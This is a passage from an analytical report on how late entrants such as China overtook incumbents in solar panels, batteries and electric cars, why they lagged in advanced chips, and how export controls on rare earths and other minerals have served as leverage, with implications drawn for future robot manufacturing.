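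Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about eleven months for an industrial explosion. Solar firms grew about that fast with factories run by people. But they could hire workers from the rest of the economy, and they bought about $30 billion of equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. In an industrial explosion, firms in every industry would be trying to grow that fast at the same time.

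### How three countries divided the work

Jonas Nahm, a political economist, argues that Chinese, German and American solar firms mostly specialised in different things. In 2009, at least 73 of 100 American solar companies were start-ups working on new technologies. More than 70 German firms sold equipment to solar factories, and by 2007 they exported about half of it, mostly to China. Chinese firms concentrated on turning designs into products they could make cheaply in large numbers. For *Scale-up Nation*, Nahm and Steinfeld (2014) interviewed people at 42 Chinese wind and solar firms and concluded that these firms had developed unique skills in this work. At Trina Solar, 346 of the 425 research staff worked on bringing technology into production.

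Innovalight, an American start-up, developed a silicon-based material that made solar cells more efficient. Its engineers had to work with the Chinese manufacturer JA Solar to adapt it for mass production, on lines developed with the German firm Roth & Rau. All three companies gained, but German panel makers lost out as they competed with Chinese factories equipped with German machines.

This arrangement increasingly suited China. By 2021 it had 97 per cent of the world's manufacturing of wafers, 85 per cent of cells and 75 per cent of modules (finished panels), according to Nahm. China's share of capacity is between 80 and 95 per cent at every stage, according to the latest figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), cited by the OECD. PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* reports that the IEA expects China still to have over 90 per cent of solar manufacturing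 capacity in 2030. A single wafer factory in Inner Mongolia could supply all of the European Union and India, according to an IEA report described in pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

### Batteries

Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and Japanese companies led the industry until South Korean ones caught up. According to *How China Beat the US in Electric Vehicle Manufacturing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Chinese research on these batteries and electric motors was about ten years behind Japan's in 2000, but within five years the gap had shrunk to less than two. The article attributes this progress to a state research programme, the growth of consumer electronics in China, and the company BYD, which made batteries for consumer products before it entered the car business in 2003. CATL, now the largest maker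 of car batteries, also grew out of a company that made batteries for phones and other gadgets.

The Chinese government then protected these firms from foreign competition. In 2015 it began publishing lists of approved battery makers. Applying was officially voluntary, but carmakers that bought from listed companies were more likely to get subsidies. By 2016 the list had 57 companies, none of them foreign, according to Quartz's *China ends policy steering EV makers to local battery firms*. South Korea's LG Chem and Samsung SDI were missing even though both made batteries in China, according to Caixin's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Hit By Battery Troubles* (2016). CATL and BYD's combined share of the world market rose from 18.2 per cent in 2015 to a third in the first ten months of 2018, according to *LG and Samsung take heart*. The government abolished the list in 2019.

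Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, used sales data from 13 countries for 2013 to 2020 to estimate how much the protected firms gained from experience. They inferred the cost of each electric car's battery from the price of the car. After allowing for general technical progress, economies of scale and the price of materials, they found that a supplier's costs fell by 9.2 per cent each time its cumulative output doubled. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, attributes 42 per cent of the total fall in costs to experience and 34 per cent to industry-wide technical progress.

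If that rate held indefinitely, a company with more experience than its rival would have these cost advantages:

| Leader's cumulative output compared with follower's | Leader's cost advantage from experience |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 9% |
| 4 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 27% |
| 18 times | 33% |

European batteries cost about 50 per cent more to make than Chinese ones, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Battery manufacturing capacity set to triple within five years*. Experience alone would explain the gap only if a Chinese maker had produced about 18 times as many batteries as a European one, so cheaper materials and nearby suppliers probably explain a good part of it.

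Chinese officials helped create the country's battery industry, but for a time they subsidised a move away from what became its most successful product, the iron-phosphate cell. Makers elsewhere had neglected these cells, which are cheap because they contain no nickel or cobalt but store less energy for their weight. Many engineers thought them unsuitable for cars. BYD used them in all its bestselling models before 2017. The government then changed its subsidies to reward longer range, which pushed carmakers towards nickel-based cells, according to CSIS's *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*. Chinese producers kept improving iron-phosphate cells anyway. TecnoAndroid's *Batterie auto elettriche* reports that they are now about 30 per cent less expensive than the main alternative and made up 57.7 per cent of installations worldwide in the first nine months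 of 2026.

From January to October 2026, CATL had 38.4 per cent of the world market for car batteries and BYD had 15.6 per cent, according to SNE Research figures in Sina Auto's *全球EV电池市场* (2026). The seven Chinese companies in the top ten together had 73.6 per cent, while the three main South Korean suppliers had 12 per cent and Panasonic of Japan had 3.5 per cent. Chinese makers also have more than half of the market outside China. Technology now also moves from China to foreign companies, since Ford makes iron-phosphate cells in North America under licence from CATL, according to MotorBox's *Batterie auto elettriche, la Cina conquista per la prima volta oltre metà*.

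### Electric cars

Foreign carmakers had spent a century improving engines and gearboxes, and Chinese firms struggled to match them. For decades, the Chinese government required foreign companies to share profits and technology with local partners, but these partnerships often failed to produce serious Chinese competitors, as Nahm told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2022. An electric car has no engine, and its most expensive part is usually the battery. *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* calls this kind of change an architectural revolution, in which newcomers can displace established firms because those firms' advantage depended on the old design.

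Electric trucks in China are a good test of this idea because the old and new producers share a country, suppliers and a government. China's five largest makers of conventional trucks have nearly 90 per cent of its truck market but sold less than half of its electric trucks in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. Companies with no combustion models sold almost 30 per cent. Some successful newcomers, such as Sany and XCMG, were already large makers of construction machinery, so they had plenty of manufacturing experience but no engine business to protect.

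Owning factories also hasn't helped incumbents that were slow to switch to new products. Toyota, Hyundai and other established carmakers have plants in Southeast Asia that could make 1.2 million cars a year, either combustion or electric, but they made fewer than 2,500 electric cars there in 2025. Existing factories are a weaker advantage if their owners keep using them to make the old product.

China made 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars produced in 2025, according to the IEA, and accounted for 40 per cent of electric car trade between major markets. Its exports doubled that year to more than 2.5 million. Foreign companies such as Tesla once accounted for most of these exports, but Chinese brands' share rose from less than two in five in 2021 to four in five in 2025. The IEA reports that exports in the first half of 2026 were more than 120 per cent higher than a year earlier.

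### How much subsidies explain

Subsidies can't directly explain much of the fall in solar panel prices, although many Western officials attribute these takeovers to subsidies. Chinese companies did receive three to eight times as much as Western ones, according to an OECD report described in *China's state subsidies up to eight times more than OECD's, report says* (Corlin, 2026). Solar was the most heavily subsidised of 15 industries that the OECD tracked from 2005 to 2024, but its subsidies averaged only 3.2 per cent of revenue, while panel prices fell by 88 per cent in little more than a decade after 2009. Chinese chip companies have lately received subsidies worth nearly 10 per cent of revenue, and they still trail the leaders.

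Subsidies and cheap loans probably mattered more, because they kept Chinese firms building when others stopped. According to Nahm's testimony, Chinese banks gave wind and solar firms $47 billion in credit lines between 2010 and 2012. This credit came just after European demand had collapsed, when few other lenders would finance new plants. Local governments often required firms to build a set capacity by a deadline or lose their grants. Chinese firms therefore already had factories when demand recovered.

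Those factories mostly made standard products. One silicon panel is much like another, so a firm could copy a production line many times, and buyers could easily switch to whoever was cheapest. According to *Global battery market entering new phase with high demand, low prices*, the IEA attributes low Chinese battery prices to fierce competition between almost 100 producers, as well as to manufacturing know-how, closely linked suppliers and cheaper battery chemistry. Each industry also supplied the next. Phone batteries led to car batteries, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says electric cars then helped China develop lidar, the laser sensors that some self-driving systems use.

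### Bankruptcies and failed entrants

China's approach was expensive, even for leading companies. Suntech was the world's largest panel maker in 2011, but its main Chinese subsidiary went into bankruptcy in 2013. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. The OECD reports that several Chinese firms were then selling below break-even and cutting jobs. In 2025, panel factories worldwide could have made 1,315 gigawatts of panels but shipped 643, according to Enerdata's *Global solar PV market trends 2026*.

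Batteries and cars show the same pattern. Many producers of the material for iron-phosphate cells are losing money, according to Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*. The IEA estimates in *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* that more than a million exported Chinese electric cars were unsold abroad by mid-2026. The battery list also made Chinese drivers pay more for electric cars while local suppliers were learning, and Barwick and colleagues estimate that consumers and firms in other countries lost $7.64 billion because of it.

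A great deal of this money was wasted if the aim was profit, but the overcapacity also drove foreign competitors out.

Other late entrants spent heavily and ended up with very little. The American start-up Solyndra borrowed over $500 million under a federal guarantee to make tube-shaped panels without silicon, and went bankrupt in 2011 after ordinary silicon panels became much cheaper. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt, founded in 2016, raised about $15 billion and had large orders from European carmakers. Its main factory never came close to its planned output, and customers including the truck maker Scania struggled to get enough cells, according to the IEA. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in 2025.

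Northvolt bought production equipment from Asia, much as Suntech had from the West. But Suntech entered when hardly anyone made panels in large numbers and subsidised buyers would accept almost any panel that worked. Northvolt's rivals had been mass-producing batteries for years, while Northvolt was also trying to make its own cathode material, develop recycling and plan several more factories. European battery makers also had few specialised workers and suppliers available.

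### Late entry or existing mass

Solar is the best evidence that a late entrant can take over an industry without having the largest industrial base. In 2004, China's manufacturing sector was still smaller than that of the United States or Japan. Those countries also had the inventors and started production earlier, but they lost the industry to China. China did, however, have low wages and extensive experience assembling goods for export.

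Batteries and electric cars fit the other reading better, because China already had the world's largest manufacturing sector when its government published its battery list in 2015. But size alone was not enough, since China had spent decades trying to build strong combustion-car brands with limited success. Conventional cars still made up almost two-thirds of its car exports in 2025, however, so its carmakers eventually advanced in combustion technology too.

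South Korea has about half of Japan's manufacturing output today, yet its companies overtook Japanese ones in lithium-ion batteries around 2011. Tesla entered the car industry with no factories, though it bought a former General Motors and Toyota plant in California and got its batteries from Panasonic. These cases suggest that the total size of a country's industry matters less than whether the country has a closely related industry or can buy from one. South Korea's electronics companies already used batteries, just as China's new truck makers already built heavy machines.

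China also started making these products in volume early, although it was late to invent them. Nahm points out that few companies were producing solar panels at scale when the first Chinese firms started, so competitors had little more production experience than they did. Barwick and colleagues estimate that China's rule favouring domestic batteries would have left the country worse off if the government had introduced it five years later.

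Countries that have tried to enter since then have found it much harder. American tariffs on Chinese panels mainly moved production to Vietnam and Malaysia, according to Nahm's testimony. The European Union wants to be able to make 30 gigawatts of panels a year by 2030, but Europe's capacity has shrunk to 10.8 gigawatts, and its wafer production has almost disappeared. Nahm also notes a concern that mass production has made conventional panels and batteries so cheap that better technologies struggle to reach the market.

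A newcomer could still catch up in humanoid robots, because companies sell so few that nobody has much experience of mass-producing them. An American attempt therefore has better prospects than the history of solar panels after 2012 would suggest. But China, which entered the solar industry late, already makes most humanoids, and its electric car industry makes batteries, motors and sensors that robots also need.

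An American robot industry would therefore need to grow faster than China's from a smaller start, as China's solar industry once did against its foreign competitors. But German and American firms were glad to sell China the machines it needed to make solar panels, and Chinese suppliers would have less reason to help an American rival.

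## Whether hardware feedback loops favour incumbents or late entrants

Without German and American machines, China would have had to learn to make panels largely by trial and error, while the established producers improved with every panel they made. A latecomer to robots could likewise have to learn by trial and error. A company that already builds robots can use them to build more, but a latecomer may be able to skip years of mistakes by copying.

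### What ten times the experience is worth

The formula for a learning curve is:

cost = C × Q^(−b)

Q is the number of units a company has made so far, C is the cost of the first one, and b measures how fast the company learns. If cost falls by 20 per cent each time Q doubles, b is about 0.32.

Suppose a leader has built 100,000 robots and a follower 10,000. The leader's cost per robot is then 10^(−0.32), or 48 per cent, of the follower's. If each robot costs the follower $50,000, the leader spends about $24,000.

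The leader's lower costs can let it grow faster. If a robot costs the leader $24,000 to build and the follower $50,000, and both sell at $55,000, the leader earns $31,000 per robot, enough to build 1.3 more. The follower earns $5,000, enough to build a tenth of one. The leader's next factory also costs less, because the robots in it cost less. Higher production also spreads the cost of design over more robots. A $1 billion design adds $1,000 to the cost of each robot if the company makes a million, but $10,000 if it makes 100,000.

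If both companies' cumulative output doubles at the same rate, the leader keeps its tenfold lead in experience. But a follower with a rich backer can grow faster. If each company built 100,000 robots over the next year, the leader's total would rise from 100,000 to 200,000 and the follower's from 10,000 to 110,000. The leader's cost advantage would fall from 52 per cent to about 17 per cent. The follower might lose a lot of money that year, which is one reason state loans mattered so much in solar.

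### Newer equipment and no old plant

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a country which industrialises late gains some advantages from being behind, because it can borrow technology that others spent decades developing and start with the latest and largest plants. German blast furnaces became better than British ones, and some later built in southern Russia were better equipped than Germany's. He also thought latecomers needed stronger institutions to raise the money, such as large banks in Germany and the state in Russia.

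A latecomer also does not already own an old factory. Suppose an existing plant can make a motor for $70, not counting the money already spent on building it. A new plant could make one for $80, of which $30 pays for the plant. The incumbent keeps its old plant, while a newcomer builds the new one. The incumbent has lower costs at first, but when its old plant wears out, it has no experience with the new equipment.

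Late entrants have an advantage because they have no old plants to protect, but this advantage would shrink in an industrial explosion. If a leader's output doubled every year, seven-eighths of its capacity would be less than three years old, so it too would have few old plants to protect.

### Why a leader might rationally stay with the old technology

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how a leading country can fall behind without anyone making a mistake. In its model, Britain and America produce food and manufactured goods, have equally large workforces and are equally good at farming. A country's manufacturing productivity rises with its total past output, but the gains diminish. Britain starts ahead in manufacturing, so it specialises there, gains more experience and widens its lead.

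Then a new technology arrives. It is better than the old one for a country with equal experience of both, but Britain has extensive experience with the old one and none with the new.

Suppose British workers earn $20 a day and American workers $10. With the old machines, a British worker makes 100 yards of cloth a day. With the new ones, a beginner makes 60 yards and an experienced worker 150.

| Producer | Labour cost per yard |
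|---|---|
| Britain, old machines | 20 cents |
| Britain, new machines at first | 33 cents |
| America, new machines at first | 17 cents |

British firms keep the old machines and American firms buy the new ones. British wages fall relative to American ones, which keeps the British factories in business for a while, but American output per worker approaches 150 yards a day and Britain loses its lead. A British firm that foresaw this still wouldn't switch, because in the model whatever one firm learns is free to every other firm in the country, so each would rather let the others pay for the learning. A well-informed government could subsidise the switch.

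Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for a late entrant to overtake the leader. The wage gap between them must be large, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new, and the new technology must eventually be much better. Their example is eighteenth-century Holland, which was rich from shipping and banking and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. They also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but the United States later pulled ahead again.

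The wage condition does not fit robots well. Cheap labour makes a country more willing to try a technology that needs many workers, but less willing to buy machines that replace them. A $100,000 robot that did one person's job would pay for itself in two and a half years at an American wage of $40,000, and in almost seven years at a Chinese wage of perhaps $15,000. Yet Chinese factories install nine times as many robots as American factories do, so wages are not decisive. The wage gap would disappear once robots did all the work.

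### How much of the learning leaks

The leader keeps its whole cost advantage if what it learns from production stays inside the company, but if all of that learning spreads to a follower, the follower reaches the same costs after making far fewer units. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much learning spreads between makers of DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data. When a new DRAM chip enters production, as much as 90 per cent of output can be defective, and experience can bring this below 10 per cent.

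One study used quarterly figures on shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. Costs fell by about 20 per cent on average each time a firm's experience doubled. Experience here means everything the firm had made itself plus about 30 per cent of what other firms had made, so a firm learned over three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. It made no difference whether the rival was in the same country or abroad.

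The table applies their figures to the two robot makers.

| Share of a rival's experience that leaks | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Leader's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 robots | 10,000 | 52% |
| 10% | 101,000 | 20,000 | 41% |
| 32%, as across borders in memory chips | 103,200 | 42,000 | 25% |
| All | 110,000 | 110,000 | 0% |

A leak of about a third halves the leader's advantage. Leakage also undermines the leapfrogging model, which assumes that learning stays inside a country. If learning crosses borders as easily as it did in memory chips, an overtaken leader can learn the new technology from the country that overtook it.

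Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips did little to reduce costs in the next. A newcomer that entered at the start of a generation would have lost little by missing the one before.

These estimates are less certain than they look, because Irwin and Klenow had to infer costs from prices and market shares. The method that gave the most precise figures may also exaggerate the leakage. They couldn't tell whether knowledge moved through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or something else. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found that firms learned most early in a chip's life.

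### Why the leading chipmakers have stayed ahead

Advanced chips are the main case in which China has spent heavily and the incumbents have stayed ahead. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC started in 2000. It lost a legal fight with TSMC, parted with its founder and fell further behind TSMC and Samsung for more than a decade, according to *是时候重估中芯国际了* (Eastland, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. SMIC fell behind before the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to the whole Chinese industry, so export controls can't explain all of the gap.

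Late entrants in chipmaking struggled to catch up partly because the leading firms kept improving their processes. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018. Huawei started selling phones with SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in 2023, when TSMC was already making 3-nanometre chips. Many solar companies could catch up because they could copy the same standard panel for years, but a chipmaker that copies the best current process will be a generation or two behind by the time it succeeds.

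Another cause is that only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, each costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and ASML needed nearly two decades to develop them before commercial use began in 2019. ASML has never sold one to China.

Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of error. If a chip had ten difficult layers and each exposure succeeded 99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of chips would survive one exposure per layer, but only 67 per cent would survive four. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real, as an analyst explains to Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

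The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019. Since October 2022 it has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced AI chips, design software and chipmaking machines from China, as ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026) outlines. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to remote use of advanced chips. Eastland reports that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba said the company might cut its data centre target because it could struggle to buy enough chips.

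The controls also help the Chinese industry by forcing local customers to buy from it. SMIC is the only Chinese company that makes 7-nanometre-class chips to order, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes China's AI companies as a captive market for it. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue was 34 per cent higher than a year earlier and its plants ran at 97 per cent of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*.

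SMIC still has far less profit to reinvest per wafer than TSMC. Eastland calculates that SMIC earned about $2,174 in revenue per standard-sized wafer in the first half of 2026 and TSMC about $8,940. At their second-quarter gross margins, SMIC would make roughly $550 of gross profit per wafer and TSMC $6,000. The gap is partly due to SMIC's large output of older, simpler chips. State funding can make up some of the difference, since Chinese chipmakers don't have to satisfy investors in the same way.

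### How far China had got by late 2026

A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026), found that SMIC had packed transistors more densely but still trailed foreign rivals significantly in efficiency. SemiAnalysis compared the performance of the chip's top version to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to Kwang and Lee. An SMIC co-founder claims that Chinese chips now match 5-nanometre performance. Huawei says a new layout gives its newer Kirin 9050 53.5 per cent higher transistor density, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. The co-founder and Huawei both have an interest in making such claims.

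China's output of advanced chips is harder to estimate. SMIC, which makes one of Huawei's AI chips, doesn't report its AI revenue separately or publish yields for its most advanced processes. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the chips from its plants, which are running near full capacity, actually work.

China has made more progress with DUV machines than with EUV. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing advanced DUV machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML sells more than 100 a year. The article relies on unnamed sources, who say the Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's.

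Copying EUV machines has been slower, even with insiders' help. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to Daily Sabah's *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). They worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The prototype produces EUV light but hadn't made a working chip by October 2026. The government is aiming for that by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years.

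A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source that it says produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. ASML's supplier Cymer reached 11 watts in 2012, seven years before commercial use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. At the same pace, China would reach commercial use in 2033. China could move faster because the method is already known to work, but the start-up seems to measure power at a point that gives a higher reading than Cymer's did, so the two figures may not be comparable.

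China's late entrants have done well in standard memory chips but poorly in the chips that matter most for AI. CXMT, which also has no EUV machines, is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9.5 per cent of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, after a loss a year earlier, and is building more plants. But no Chinese company yet makes large volumes of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI chips need.

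### What this means for robots and automated factories

Anyone can buy a robot and take it apart, so in this respect robots are more like solar panels than EUV machines. Taking one apart would reveal the layout and the choice of parts, but not how the maker hardened the gears or tested the motors. A fully automated factory would be harder to copy, because its owner could sell the products without ever letting a rival see the machines or the software that ran them.

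Humanoid designs also haven't settled. A company that built a million humanoids would have about 18 times as much experience as the whole industry has gained since the start of 2025. Chinese and Japanese motor and gear makers would be harder to catch because they have much more experience.

If new designs kept making copied robots obsolete, as Kokotajlo expects, whoever had the best AI for designing robots would have the advantage, even if they started making robots late. Once the improvements became small, copying would work better, and the country with the most parts makers would benefit.

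The speed of growth matters as much as the difficulty of copying. To build a tenfold lead in cumulative output over a rival that was still learning to copy it, a leader would need 3.3 doublings. That would take 20 years at the recent growth rate of the world's robot stock, which took six years to double, but 3.3 years at one doubling a year. If a critical machine took as long to copy as EUV lithography (2019 to perhaps 2030), a leader doubling its output every year would have grown it about 2,000-fold in the meantime.

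Secrecy is the hardest part to predict. China's EUV prototype depended on engineers who had worked at ASML. If hardly any humans knew the designs, as Kokotajlo expects, much less might leak than in the memory chip industry. But if someone stole the AI and its design files, a rival could get nearly all of the leader's knowledge at once, though it would still have to build the factories.

| Condition | Whom it favours |
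|---|---|
| Rivals can buy the product and the machines that make it | Late entrants |
| One company makes a critical machine and can't or won't sell it to rivals | Incumbents |
| The design settles for years | Late entrants |
| The design changes every few months | The best designer, even if it started late |
| Output doubles faster than rivals can copy | Incumbents |
| Engineers change employers and take their knowledge with them | Late entrants |
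| AI makes the designs and nobody steals them | Incumbents |
| A government pays for years of losses | Late entrants |

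## Export controls on minerals and magnets as tests of leverage

China can't buy ASML's best machines, but it dominates the supply of the magnets robot makers need for their motors. It has restricted exports of minerals or magnets several times since 2010, and these restrictions help show how much a cut-off hurts buyers and how fast they recover.

### From ore to magnet

Most robot joints have motors with permanent magnets. Copper coils produce a moving magnetic field, and the magnets follow it and turn the joint. A motor can also work without permanent magnets if electric current magnetises the moving part, but such motors are usually heavier or less efficient. Weight matters in a robot arm because each joint has to carry the motors between it and the end of the arm.

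The strongest common magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, and makers often add dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. All four are rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful but hard to separate because they are chemically so similar.

China's share of the rare-earth industry rises at each stage from mining to finished magnets. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of sintered magnets, the high-performance kind, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025 but produced only 8,900 tonnes of processed compounds and metals, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS). A consultancy's estimate, cited third-hand in the German investor article *Seltene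 Erden* (2026), puts American magnet production at just 300 tonnes and demand at about 48,000 tonnes.

Production of gallium, which some specialised chips need, is even more concentrated. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) reports that China made 99 per cent of the world's new gallium in 2025. China also produced 82 per cent of natural graphite, a battery material, according to *Graphite* (USGS, 2026). Its share of antimony mining is smaller. *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026) estimates that China mined 40,000 of the world's 110,000 tonnes of the metal, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants.

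### The 2010 cut to Japan

In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the rest of the year to 8,000 tonnes, 72 per cent less than in the same period of 2009, according to the Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy*. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat in disputed waters. According to Seaman (2019), many people accused China of then stopping rare-earth shipments to Japan for two months, which China vehemently denied. Japan released the captain later in September, but it was also under other diplomatic pressure, so it is hard to say how much the minerals influenced its decision.

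Dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. Adamas Intelligence's *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risk of demand destruction* points out that the dispute wasn't the only cause, because prices had started to climb months before it. China had also raised export duties and clamped down on illegal production.

Prices then collapsed. Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who advised the US Defense Department, found that Chinese exporters had evaded the restrictions, according to Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust*. Some sold rare earths mixed with small amounts of other materials. Conversable Economist's *The Rare Earths Shortage* (2015) explains that investors were already opening mines in the United States and Australia by 2010, and that users found alternatives. Japan's government worked with industry to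 reduce demand, which fell to 30 per cent below its 2010 level, according to the IEA.

This recovery is weaker evidence that mineral embargoes fail than is often claimed. Buyers escaped the high prices within a few years, but low prices then hurt the new suppliers, and Molycorp, which owned the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Buyers also became more dependent on Chinese magnets, as China's share of sintered magnets rose from about half in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024.

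### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and for germanium, which is used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. It added antimony in 2024, and that December it banned exports of all three to the United States.

The ban did little damage to American gallium users. In *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) find that prices rose sharply but American consumption held up. Consumption was 19,700 kilograms in 2022, 17,800 in 2023 and about 19,000 in 2025, the year of the ban. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, at an average price about 30 per cent higher, but still cost only about $15 million in total.

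Canada, Japan and Germany had become important suppliers to the United States. But if China makes 99 per cent of new gallium, much of what these countries sold must have originated in China or come from recycled scrap. Kumar and Kotasthane note that when a ban targets a single country, some supply still reaches it through others. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if China stopped selling gallium to everyone.

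Germanium was harder to replace. China's total exports of germanium metal fell by almost four-fifths between the first nine months of 2023 and the same period of 2025. The average price rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026). American imports of germanium metal and dioxide together fell from 32,000 kilograms to 24,000 in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane think stockpiles and recycling probably filled the gap, but the United States hasn't published an estimate of germanium consumption since 2021.

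Antimony shows how long a price shock can last even when other countries have mines. The price rose from $9.80 a pound in August 2024 to $27.50 in June 2025, and was still $20.30 that November. By then one company had started mining in Montana and another had begun building a mine in Idaho, with $80 million in conditional funding from the Department of War.

### The magnet controls of 2025

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven more rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them. This time the rule applied to every country, so buyers couldn't get around it by ordering through Canada or Japan.

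Factories began to stop within about two months. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift car in Japan. The IEA estimates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. Carmakers would have paid that, but for several weeks some couldn't get the magnets at any price.

Binder's finding that mining is only about 1 per cent of output has the same limitation. It shows that an automated economy could afford to pay much more for minerals, but not what happens when a supplier refuses to sell.

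After talks in London that June, China approved more licences, and the United States lifted restrictions it had imposed a few weeks earlier on chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines. Magnet exports recovered over the following months. But in April 2026, a year after the controls began, dysprosium and terbium still cost around five times as much in Europe as in China.

In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls. It also required licences for foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese technology, which would have stopped buyers from avoiding the controls by going through third countries. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. After he met President Xi in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States shelved the tariff, as Exame's *China dá mais dois meses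 de trégua aos EUA* (2026) recounts, and suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

The tariff was a response to China's new rules, so China gained little by having it shelved. The rule on subsidiaries predated China's new rules, so its suspension was a real concession.

The IEA estimates that the October rules, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it is the value of the products that depend on rare earths, and manufacturers would ration their supplies and redesign their products, as they did after 2010.

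### What happened when the truce ran out

China's suspension of its new rare earth controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later that month, it also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027.

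The April 2025 licences stayed in force throughout, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A ban on sales to the American military also stayed in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The United States has proposed a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December.

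American officials complain that China hasn't kept its promises on rare earths. 聯合新聞網's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, repeats an unnamed think tank's claim that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were 75 per cent lower a year after the deal. That is hard to reconcile with Johnston's figures, in which American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals rose by 169 per cent in 2025. But much of that increase was in cheaper materials, so imports of those used in magnets could still have fallen.

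### New mines and magnet plants outside China

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns Molycorp's former mine. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The average market price in 2025 was $69, so at that price the government would pay $41 a kilogram, or $123 million a year if MP produced 3,000 tonnes. That is a small sum for a defence ministry, and the guarantee protects MP from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp.

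MP promised to build a second magnet plant, due to start in 2028, and raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. Even at full output, it would supply only about a fifth of estimated American demand in 2025.

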